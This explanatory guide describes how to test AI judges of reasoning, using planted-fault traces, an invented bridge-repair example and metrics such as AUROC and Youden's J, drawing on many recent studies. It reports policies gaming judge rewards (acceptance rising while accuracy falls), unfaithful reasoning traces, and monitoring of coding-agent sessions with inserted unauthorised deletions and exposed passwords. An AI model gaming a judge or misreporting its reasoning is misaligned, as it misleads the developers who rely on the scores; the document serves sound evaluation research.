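# How to validate an AI judge of reasoning: test artefacts of known quality, discrimination tests and score optimisation

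## What a judge of reasoning does and why it needs its own tests

An AI judge of reasoning is a language model that reads another model's reasoning and returns a score or verdict on it. The judge reads a reasoning trace, which is the written record of how the model reached an answer or decision, including actions such as searches or commands. It applies a set of written criteria called a rubric. Developers use judges where no program can check the work. In health care, for example, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes models that score responses against criteria written by experts. Developers use the scores to rank models, filter training data, and provide rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The model whose outputs are scored is called the policy. All of these uses depend on the judge giving lower scores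 to worse reasoning, and testing is needed to find out whether a particular judge does so.

The practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named it "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model) and tested it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, but human ratings were slow and expensive. Six models answered 80 two-turn questions, and 58 expert-level raters cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

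GPT-4 did less well at judging reasoning. On a small set of maths questions, it passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including one on an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. The failures fell to 6 when it was asked to work out its own solution before grading, and to 3 when it was shown that solution as a reference.

Judges improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026. *JudgeBench* (2024) collected hard pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct, and a GPT-4o judge picked the correct one 56.6% of the time, not much better than chance. In spring 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes) measured accuracy of about 96% on the same benchmark for the best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

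### An invented example: the damaged bridge

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a town asks a model what to do about a damaged bridge. The bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing this year, and a collapse would cost 200 million. A weight limit would cut the risk to 0.5%. We assume that closing the bridge would remove the loss altogether.

| Option | Cost of the measure | Expected loss from collapse | Total expected cost |
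|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2% × 200 million = 4 million | 4 million |
| Close the bridge | 3 million | 0 | 3 million |
| Set a weight limit | 1 million | 0.5% × 200 million = 1 million | 2 million |

The sound trace finds all three options, does this arithmetic and chooses the weight limit.

One damaged version, the closure trace, leaves out the weight limit. It compares closure, at 3 million, with doing nothing, at 4 million, and recommends closure, which costs the town 1 million more than necessary. Its statements about those two options are true. Another damaged version, the misreading trace, misreads 2% as 0.2%. With that figure, doing nothing costs 0.4 million and a weight limit costs 1.1 million, so the trace recommends doing nothing, which has a true expected cost of 4 million. Its logic is otherwise sound.

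### What goes in and what comes out

A judge of the bridge advice would receive the town's question, the trace and the rubric. Some judges also receive a reference answer. The judge may compare two traces and name the better one, score a single trace, or mark each rubric criterion as met or unmet. Zheng and colleagues point out that comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single scores scale better but can miss small differences, and they may shift if the judge model changes.

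Marking by criterion is common where the score will serve as a reward. In the set-up that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, take as their reference, the judge sees the question, the response and one criterion at a time, writes a short critique and returns true or false. Other versions ask for a rating from 0 to 10. A simple formula then turns the verdicts into one number:

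score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

A criterion can also carry a negative weight, which penalises an undesirable property, as in the rubrics of *EvoRubrics* (2026).

For the bridge, a rubric might have three criteria: the trace considers every serious option (weight 2), uses the town's figures correctly (weight 2), and makes a choice that follows from its own comparison (weight 1). The sound trace earns 5/5. The closure trace fails on options and the misreading trace fails on figures, so each earns 3/5 if the judge notices the fault. Without the criterion about options, the closure trace would earn 3/3 even from a judge that applied the rubric correctly. In practice, a judge is therefore a model together with its prompt and rubric, and a test has to cover the combination.

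In evaluation, somebody averages such scores over many tasks and ranks models by the result. In training, the score does more. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to the same question, eight in the experiments of Zhang, Li and colleagues, and shifts the policy towards the ones that scored above the group's average. The algorithm has no access to quality except through the score, so it reinforces whatever raises the score. In a small training run in *Autorubric* (2026), the mean rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third and then declined. Criteria about style, phrasing and format gained most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unresolved. (Process reward models, which score each step of a trace, play a similar part in training.)

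### Correct answers, sound reasoning, good outcomes, faithful reports

People run these four together, and a judge can too.

An answer is correct if it is true or, for a decision, if it is the best option given the information available at the time. Reasoning is sound if it starts from the right facts, each step follows, and nothing important is missing. The outcome is what happens afterwards. A trace is faithful if it shows how the model actually reached its answer.

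A model can reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning. For example, it could recommend the weight limit on the grounds that councils like a compromise. How often this happens depends on the model and on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and classed the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers as flawed, depending on the model. *GRACE* (2026) found that, among traces with at least one step that the supplied text did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

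The results differ for stronger models. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists looked for the first false step in each solution, as did language models in a separate debate, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only 2. In the other 22, the model had repaired the mistake, made it on a branch it was only exploring, or made it in a side claim or a number that did not affect the result. Right answers with broken arguments were rare in this sample, but they are the cases where a judge of reasoning can add most to an answer key.

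The same data show that a check of the final answer can score well without judging the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues scored their judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed. Guessing scores 0.5. A rule that only compares the final answer with the key scores 0.888, yet it catches none of the 24 faulty traces with correct answers. When eight language-model judges received the certified answer, they caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty traces with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that they improved on the 24.

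Outcomes also mislead because a judge that learns how things turned out, and marks accordingly, will usually prefer the misreading trace. Psychologists call this outcome bias. A town that follows the misreading trace has a 98% chance of ending the year with the bridge standing and nothing spent, the best possible result. A town that follows the sound trace has a 0.5% risk of spending a million and losing the bridge anyway.

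Suppose the town's message mentions that the mayor favours a weight limit, and the model chooses one for that reason but then writes out the arithmetic in the table. The answer is correct and the written reasoning is sound, but the trace is unfaithful because it misreports where the answer came from. The misreading trace, by contrast, may be a faithful record of a mistake. A judge that only reads the trace cannot tell whether it is faithful. That takes experiments on the policy itself, such as removing the remark about the mayor to see whether the advice changes. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) cites earlier work in which biased inputs changed a model's answers but not its stated reasoning.

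The term "faithfulness" can mislead here because some papers use it to mean soundness. Mittal and Arike use it for whether each step follows from the ones before and whether the essential steps are present, and *GRACE* uses it for whether the supplied text supports a step.

### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

The usual evidence for a judge is its average agreement with human raters. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judge variants on agents that operate phones. Variants with a higher F1 against human labels (a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms) also ranked the agents more as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using average agreement to choose a judge for ranking ordinary agents on ordinary tasks.

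But a judge's average agreement with humans will be high if the test mostly compares models of very different quality. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with humans 70% of the time when the two models were close and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better.

The raw percentage also includes lucky guesses. Cohen's kappa corrects for them: κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges through about 541,000 judgments and found that "85% agreement" on the 2023 question set corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance on an even two-way choice would only lower 85% to 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and the kappa includes. A judge's rank can also differ widely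 between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 by kappa on that question set and twentieth on JudgeBench.

More serious, to my mind one might say, is the problem of rare faults.

 

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything, which would be right about 92.5% of the time.

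Serious faults can go unflagged in a deployed system even when the judge records them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic quality gate flagged no conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order, and 113 of the 114 were filed under "brand voice" because the rubric had no category for such faults. The gate also didn't use the judge's quality scores and responded only to crashes and fixed checks. The case is therefore evidence of problems with the rubric and the gate's design more than with the model's ability to detect faults.

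Small biases also matter when people use the scores to decide which of two systems is better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that uncorrected scores from a judge with "almost perfect" agreement can still lead to far too many false findings that two systems differ. For most agreement measures on rating-scale data, the excess of false findings disappeared only when agreement passed 0.99.

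Finally, agreement on a fixed sample describes only the traces in that sample, and training against the judge changes the traces. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, with a judge's opinion of each solution as the only reward. With one combination of judge and model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.78 to 0.99 while the model's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, the same model reached 0.65. With a stronger judge, accuracy stayed at 0.61, though acceptance still rose from 0.66 to 0.78. These models are very small, but other studies support the warning about fixed samples. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that judges' agreement scores on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect how useful the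 judges were in training, and Zhang, Li and colleagues found that more accurate judgments do not always train better models.

### Three tests

Three tests look for these failures directly.

- **Known quality:** the tester gives the judge test artefacts, which are traces whose quality the tester knows in advance, and checks whether the worse ones get lower scores.
- **Damage by stage:** the tester spoils a sound trace at one stage of deliberation at a time (framing the question, gathering evidence, finding options, weighing them, choosing, or revising) and checks whether the score falls for each.
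- **Score optimisation:** the tester trains or selects a policy for high scores from the judge and checks, with a better measure kept out of the optimisation, whether its reasoning improves as well.

The bridge traces can be used unchanged in the first two tests, since the closure trace is damaged at the stage of finding options and the misreading trace at the stage of gathering evidence. The sound trace is as necessary as the damaged ones, because a judge can catch most flaws and still flag many correct steps. When Mittal and Arike replaced single steps in verified maths solutions with illogical ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the replacements, the highest share of the three judges tested. It also flagged 29.6% of the original, correct steps, nearly three times as many as either of the other judges.

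## Making test artefacts whose quality is known

To test whether a judge scores worse reasoning lower, a tester needs traces that are certainly worse. The tester can damage a verified trace, ask experts to find the mistakes in model outputs, or plant a fault of chosen severity in a record of real work. Damaging a trace gives the most control. Natural mistakes are closer to what a judge will see in use, but the tester can't choose their kind or location. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of laying out a trace. The researchers considered natural errors too hard to control across layouts, so they put one error into each of 42 correct traces and verified every one by hand.

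### Damaging a verified trace

The starting trace has to be sound throughout, and a correct answer does not guarantee that. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,179 maths solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and took 12,784 checkable steps from them. Even expert material needs checking. For *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of flawed solutions described below, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) damaged expert explanations. They started with 187 and kept 95, and some of the rejects had mistakes in the original data.

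Next, the tester picks one fault and one place for it, so that a drop in the score has only one possible cause. Some kinds of fault are harder to detect than others, so a test set made only of contradictions would make most judges look better than they are. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared chains of reasoning that had a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented fact. Missing premises were the hardest to detect, both for human readers and for every model tested. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, four judges labelled at most about a third of the planted conceptual defects as errors.

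Cornish and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 make the edit, with instructions to change only the mathematical claim and to write a falsehood that could pass for a common student mistake. They also tried a simple program that shifts the last number in a step or swaps an operator. The program takes little compute and is repeatable, but it doesn't check whether the new claim is false. It can turn "17 is odd" into "13 is odd", which is still true.

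An edit near the start of a trace also has to be carried through the later steps. If the misreading trace gave the risk as 0.2% but still put the expected loss at 4 million, it would have a second fault that is easier to spot. A judge could catch the bad multiplication without looking at the town's message, and so miss the misreading. The misreading trace therefore recalculates everything that follows from the wrong figure.

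The tester now has to confirm that the edit did harm. Cornish and colleagues asked three models to compare each original step with its damaged copy, and on average the models found 97.8% of the edits effective. GPT-5.2 was one of the three, so it was partly marking its own work. The human audit is more reassuring. Four annotators labelled 219 items and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of them, and in 7 of the 9 disagreements the model had called an edit a failure where the person thought it had worked. When the researchers left out every edit that the models had rejected, their main measure moved by no more than 0.01 for any system. (They built the pairs to test programs that translate informal maths into a language that a computer can check, but the same procedure would serve for a judge.)

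Their check tests for a false statement, so it would reject the closure trace as a failed edit, because everything in that trace is true. To find out whether an omission does harm, the tester has to redo the decision with the missing piece put back. Leaving out the weight limit does harm, because the limit is 1 million cheaper than closure. If the limit only cut the risk to 1.5%, its total cost would be 1 + 3 = 4 million. Closure would then be the best choice, and the omission would cost the town nothing.

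The tester also cannot just check whether the final answer changed. In four of the damaged maths solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, the answer was right by coincidence, despite a significant error in the calculation.

The tester must also confirm that nothing else changed. A program can do part of this check. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in scientific papers, uses one to drop any edit that is identical to the original, overlaps an edit already accepted, or breaks the document's formatting. The researchers then read a sample of 40 edits, ten of each type. A program cannot detect whether a rewritten sentence has become vaguer or more confident, so a person still has to read some of the edits.

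Finally, the set needs harmless edits as controls. In the bridge trace, "a 2% chance" could become "a 1-in-50 chance", or the paragraph about closure could move ahead of the one about doing nothing. Neither change affects the quality of the advice, so neither should affect the score. If a harmless rewording and the misreading each lower the score by half a point, the judge has reacted to the editing, and there is no evidence that it detected the fault. The same model or person should therefore make both kinds of edit, at the same place in the trace.

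### The bridge as a graded set

A sound trace and one damaged copy make a matched pair. With a second damaged copy, the tester can also see whether the score falls further as the fault gets worse. In each damaged copy below, the fault is a misreading of the 2% risk of collapse. All versions use the assumption, implied by the town's figures, that a weight limit cuts the risk by three quarters. Costs are in millions.

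| Version | Risk used | Do nothing | Close | Weight limit | Recommendation | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2% | 4 | 3 | 2 | Weight limit | 2 |
| Slightly damaged | 1.6% | 3.2 | 3 | 1.8 | Weight limit | 2 |
| Badly damaged | 0.2% | 0.4 | 3 | 1.1 | Do nothing | 4 |

The badly damaged version is the misreading trace from before. The slightly damaged one reasons from a wrong figure but gives the right advice. A judge of reasoning should mark it down a little, while a judge of decisions alone should score it the same as the sound trace. The tester has to decide which kind of judge they want before seeing any scores.

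The harm an edit does can be out of proportion to its size. If the trace uses a risk of r per cent, its estimated cost is 2r million for doing nothing and 1 + r/2 million for a weight limit. Doing nothing looks cheaper when 2r < 1 + r/2, or when r is below about 0.67. Misreading 2% as 0.7% therefore costs the town nothing, but misreading it as 0.6% costs the town 2 million. A tester who lowered the figure in even steps would see no change in the advice until the figure fell below about 0.67%, when the advice would switch to doing nothing.

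The closure trace doesn't belong on this scale because it has a different kind of fault, even though the 1 million it wastes would place it between the two damaged versions. If a judge scored it below the misreading trace, the judge might simply treat omissions as worse than wrong figures.

### Damage with a strength setting

Software can damage good responses in bulk and by set amounts. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts from good responses in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili and uses a program to apply five kinds of edit, each at a strength of 0.3 or 0.6. One edit removes the last 30% or 60% of the sentences. Others shuffle sentences, alter numbers or delete names. Another nine edits apply to the records of agents that use tools, such as passing a wrong value to a tool or inserting a call to a tool that does not exist. Nobody has to label which response is better, because the copy is made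 by damaging the original.

The most useful of the five edits is padding, which adds repeated sentences to the end of a text. Most damaging edits shorten a text or leave its length unchanged, so a judge that favours long answers could pass a test built from them. Padding makes the text longer and worse. KC tried it on one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which preferred the padded copy in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi. These are 3 and 10 out of 40 comparisons, based on ten responses per language, so the gap is only weak evidence that the languages differ.

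"Better by construction" is also slightly too strong. An edit that alters numbers leaves a text without numbers unchanged, and cutting the last sentence may remove only a needless closing remark. Under KC's formula for padding, both strengths add exactly one sentence, so the setting makes no difference. These problems are easy to find, but only if someone counts how many copies changed and reads a sample of them. KC notes that the edits are deliberately crude and do not cover subtle faults such as a nearly fluent fabrication.

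### Mistakes that experts have found

*FindTheFlaws* combines natural and manufactured mistakes. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, Lojban (an invented language with a strict logical grammar) and some law.

| Dataset | Where the flaws come from | How they were confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own answers to 319 medical questions, 80% of them wrong | Two clinicians for each question |
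| CELS | 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on law, surgery and Lojban, half of them for the wrong side | Two or three experts, sentence by sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4's drafts of misleading science solutions, most of them reworked by specialists | The same specialists, most of them with doctorates |
| Modified TheoremQA | Errors that GPT-4 put into expert explanations | Hand review by the researchers |
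| Python650 | Bugs that GPT-4 put into correct programs | Test cases, then two programmers |

Only the first dataset is fully natural. In the second, the models made their own mistakes, but the researchers had told them which side to argue.

Expert labels are slow to produce and often uncertain. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key, and Recchia and colleagues set those aside as unreliable. In the surgical arguments, the two reviewers disagreed about whether to object to 479 of 2,383 sentences, about a fifth. The researchers marked these as ambiguous and left them out of the scoring. That is sensible for a test set, but it removes the sentences on which a judge would most need guidance, so results on the rest will look better than results in practice.

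When testers know where the mistake in an argument is, they can check whether the judge found it, which is a stricter test than checking whether the judge called the argument flawed. In a conference version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried models from 2024 and 2025 on both tasks. On arguments about whether a program was correct, the best model reached an F1 of 0.970 at telling good arguments from bad ones, but it named the problem in only 77% of the bad ones. They also collected 294 arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons. The best model named the problem in 40% of these and individual programmers in 26%, so some of the labels may be debatable.

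### Faults planted in real work

Unlike a tidy maths solution, a record of real work has a realistic length and plenty of irrelevant detail, but nobody has verified all of it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three damaged copies of each paper, normally with four errors per copy, one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general text. Across the three copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. A subtle numerical error was a second decimal that differed between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100.

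Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers. These systems write reports instead of giving scores, but the design would suit a judge equally well. Detection rose from subtle to blatant errors for most types of error and almost every system, which is some evidence that the grades reflect how easy an error is to detect. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that the grades are comparable only within a type, so a subtle error in a citation may be harder or easier to detect than a subtle error in an equation. They also kept an unedited copy of each paper to measure false alarms. Because real papers contain mistakes, they checked each definite complaint about an unedited copy before counting it as a false alarm.

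Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) did something similar with 2,904 records of coding sessions. An editing agent took genuine sessions and inserted one failure into each, such as an exposed password, an ignored instruction or an unauthorised deletion. It aimed for a chosen severity from 1 to 10. A filter removed sessions that had become implausible, for example because they contained the result of a command that nobody had run.

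The agent did not always produce the severity it was aiming for, so Apollo Research made the final labels separately. Several models, which were told what the agent had inserted, scored each session and then reviewed and corrected the scores in stages. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of the 100 sessions they read. That figure will be too high if they used the same sessions to make the adjustments.

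Apollo Research names circularity as its most important caveat. The test scores model judges against labels that models produced, so a judge can do well by agreeing with the labelling process even if that process is wrong. This affects the scores in the labels more than the facts behind them. The edit determines whether a session contains an exposed password, but whether the exposure deserves a 5 or a 7 is the opinion of other models. The bridge set avoids the problem only because its costs can be calculated, which is seldom possible for real decisions.

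### Are planted faults easier to spot?

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on planted mistakes in simple tasks such as Sudoku, hoping that they would learn to correct themselves. This worked less well than reinforcement learning, even though the researchers had correct solutions and perfect checkers. When asked to write mistakes, a language model would often announce that it was making one, or make one that looked unnatural. The study provides little direct evidence about judges because it tested training on toy problems, but a judge could exploit such faults to spot planted mistakes.

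By contrast, *FindTheFlaws* reports a lower score on planted faults than on natural ones. The best model's F1 was 0.937 on GPT-4's natural medical mistakes and 0.799 on the science solutions that specialists had reworked to mislead. The comparison is loose because the subjects differ, but it suggests that planted faults need not be easy to detect if a specialist writes them carefully.

A better comparison uses the same problems for both kinds. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of turning word problems into mathematical optimisation models, built three test sets from 484 problems with verified solutions. One contains the clean solutions, another contains 1,266 copies with a single planted error each, and the third contains 6,292 attempts by 13 AI models, labelled by specialists. A detector made of several cooperating agents beat a single-model detector on all three sets. The planted errors therefore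 gave the same ranking as the models' own attempts, though the study compared only two detectors.

Mistakes in the natural set were also unevenly spread across types. Errors in defining variables appeared in 1,126 of the attempts, and errors in stating the objective in only 92. A planted set that covers every type of error will show where a detector is weak, but the detector's average score on that set is a poor guide to how many faults it will miss in use. I would lean towards using planted faults for diagnosis and keeping a smaller natural set to check whether the judges rank in the same order on real mistakes.

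### Marks left by the editing

Even a well-chosen fault can be made obvious by a change of tone, an odd phrase or an extra sentence. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant, in which one conversation has a single flaw in a single turn, such as an invented answer, a forgotten instruction or a needless refusal. To keep the flaw from standing out, the flawed turn has to match the others in tone and length, and the assistant may not announce the flaw beforehand.

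Tang and colleagues' deeper objection to matched pairs is that a judge shown two texts side by side that differ in one sentence only has to find that sentence and decide which version is better, without assessing the whole. They therefore wrote the two conversations separately, from the same source documents and under the same pressure. If the flaw is an invented answer, both users ask something that the documents do not cover, and one assistant makes up a reply while the other admits that it does not know. A judge earns credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

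This freedom makes the labels harder to guarantee, because a second flaw can appear anywhere. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed three rounds of automatic checks, which included a search for unsupported claims outside the flawed turn. The researchers then read 120 of the remaining pairs and found 17 that were mislabelled or ambiguous, mostly among the pairs that were hardest for judges. They dropped the hardest 5% from the published set, which probably removed some good difficult items too.

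A simpler solution for a judge that scores one trace at a time is to keep the tight matched pair and show the two copies separately. *EngTrace* does this with single steps and counts a defect as caught only if the judge flags the damaged step and passes the untouched one.

A tester can also look for telltale marks directly by hiding the town's message and asking a model to tell the misreading trace from a harmlessly edited copy. Without the message, nothing in the trace shows whether 2% or 0.2% is right, so a model that does much better than chance over many such pairs must be using something other than the fault. This test works only for faults that cannot be seen from the trace alone, which rules out contradictions.

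### One model family as author, checker and judge

In *RankJudge*, GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and it ranked second of 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a preference for its own prose would not obviously help a judge here. More likely, the author and judge apply similar criteria for what counts as, say, an evasive answer. The checking could add to the effect, because GPT-5.5 kept only the pairs in which it detected the intended flaw. Whatever the cause, a judge's score on faults written by its own model family does not allow a fair comparison with other judges. The tester can leave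 that judge out of the ranking or have several families write the faults.

Judges can show no family bias and still miss most errors. In *EngTrace*, removing the judge from the same family as the model under test changed that model's score by at most 0.006. But when one model's responses are excluded, each judge accepted between 90% and 97% of the incorrect steps it saw.

Apollo Research tested combinations of judges and found that models from the same family share many of their errors. For each session, the researchers took the difference between a judge's score and the reference label. These differences correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging can only cancel independent errors, so a second judge from the same family adds little. Averaging judges from different companies worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model, and two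 cheap models together often beat one expensive model.

Adding other judges to the best single judge improved results only slightly. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference labels. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The true gains may be even smaller, because the researchers chose these combinations on the same data they used to score them. The labels also came from several models working together, so part of the improvement may only reflect the similarity between one panel and another.

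### Leaks into training

Once a test set is public, later models may train on it. A judge that remembers the correct version of a trace can spot an altered figure without reasoning. This risk is especially high for damaged versions of well-known benchmarks, because the originals have been online for years. Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers that appeared after the knowledge cut-off of every model they used. The models could not have remembered those papers, but they could still have remembered the surrounding literature. Given the same detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 caught about a fifth of the planted citation errors in astrophysics and nearly three fifths in machine learning. The researchers think this is because the models know the machine-learning literature better.

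A private set is the simplest protection, but outsiders cannot check it. The other approach is to publish the method and make new items for each test, as *RankJudge* allows. For the bridge, a program could draw new costs and risks each time and recalculate the table. It would have to discard some draws. For example, if the other figures stay the same, the closure trace is worse than the sound one only when the weight limit brings the risk below 1%. Above that level, closing the bridge is the cheapest choice.

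## Measuring whether worse reasoning gets a lower score

Once the matched pairs are ready, the tester runs the judge on every trace and compares the scores. One statistic is rarely enough, because a judge can score the better trace higher in every pair and still fail as a filter, for example by scoring most sound traces below the cut-off.

### Pairs in the right order

The most direct measure is the share of matched pairs in which the sound trace scores higher, with ties counting as half:

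share in order = (pairs with the sound trace higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Guessing gets 50%, and so does giving every trace the same score.

Giving half credit for ties can hide how often a judge prefers the damaged reasoning. Suppose two judges each get 80% on 100 pairs. One orders 80 pairs correctly and 20 the wrong way round. The other orders 60 correctly and ties on 40, so it never prefers a damaged trace. The second judge's scale may be too coarse, but that is a less serious problem than preferring the damaged reasoning in a fifth of pairs. Testers should therefore also report the ties.

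The share of pairs scored in the right order also doesn't measure the size of the score gap. A judge that gives every sound trace 9.0 and every damaged copy 8.9 gets 100%.

A related measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), compares every sound trace with every faulty one, including traces about different problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sound trace scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, again with half credit for ties. AUROC is the better measure for a judge that will filter a mixed collection, because a judge can order every matched pair correctly and still score faulty traces on easy problems above sound traces on hard ones.

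### Faults caught minus false alarms

Some judges return a verdict instead of a score, and any score becomes a verdict once somebody sets a cut-off. The tester then needs two rates, the share of damaged traces that the judge flags and the share of sound traces that it flags by mistake:

J = detection rate − false alarm rate

Statisticians call this Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags at random or flags everything. Balanced accuracy, which Yeadon and colleagues used for their physics solutions, equals (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it contains the same information. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on matched pairs, the share in order also equals (J + 1) ÷ 2. It is the average over all pairs, where a pair counts as 1 if the judge flags only the damaged copy, 0 if it flags only the sound trace, and ½ if it gives both the same verdict.

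Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that J matters for ranking models because the difference a judge measures between two models is the real difference multiplied by J. If one policy produces faulty traces 30% of the time and another 10%, a judge with a J of 0.65 will put them 13 points apart instead of 20. They prefer J to accuracy and F1, which both change with the share of faulty traces in the test set.

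Youden's J doesn't account for how rare faults are or how much each kind of mistake matters. In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because it has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. A developer who has to pay someone to check every flag might reasonably prefer B, which flags 116 responses to A's 196.

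A judge can raise its detection rate just by being stricter, but it will then also flag sound reasoning more often. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect that a legal citation does not support the claim attached to it. A prompt that tied the check to the cited page caught more bad citations, but it also raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 25 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

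### Graded damage

For graded damage, as in the bridge set, a suitable measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same traces, one by known quality and one by score:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of traces and d is the difference between a trace's two ranks. This short form assumes no ties. If a judge scores the slightly damaged bridge trace highest, the sound one next and the badly damaged one last, the differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

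A perfect ρ on one set of three means little, because a random ordering would get it one time in six. The tester needs many sets, and should calculate ρ within each set before averaging so that differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the result. Like the share in order, ρ ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

### The judge's own noise

A judge often gives the same trace different scores on different runs. A drop of half a point is convincing if repeat scores vary by a tenth of a point, and unconvincing if they vary by a whole point. The tester can therefore divide the drop by the noise:

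relative drop = (mean score of sound traces − mean score of damaged copies) ÷ s

The noise, s, is the typical standard deviation of the judge's scores across repeated runs on the same unchanged trace. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, used three runs per response. If the runs are independent, averaging the scores from k runs divides the noise by √k.

A judge's scores for the same response can vary widely between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variation in scores to the judge's own randomness. It concluded that an 8 and a 9 from a single run are not evidence of a difference in quality. Averages over many items can look much steadier than individual verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point but changed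 the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. But totals can also vary. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B caught 44.5%, 41.9% and 33.5% of the faulty steps in three runs on the same 200 maths solutions.

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) measured how much planted faults lowered the scores given by some of the newest AI judges, and how much scores varied between repeat gradings. He made seven copies of a good data science project, each with one planted fault, and had seven models grade every version three times. The original averaged 95%. A copy that stated the wrong main finding averaged 92%, and one whose paper described a correction that the analysis did not make averaged 90%. In a separate check on other projects, a grader's three scores for the same submission differed by almost 4 points on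 average, which is about as much as the wrong main finding lowered the score.

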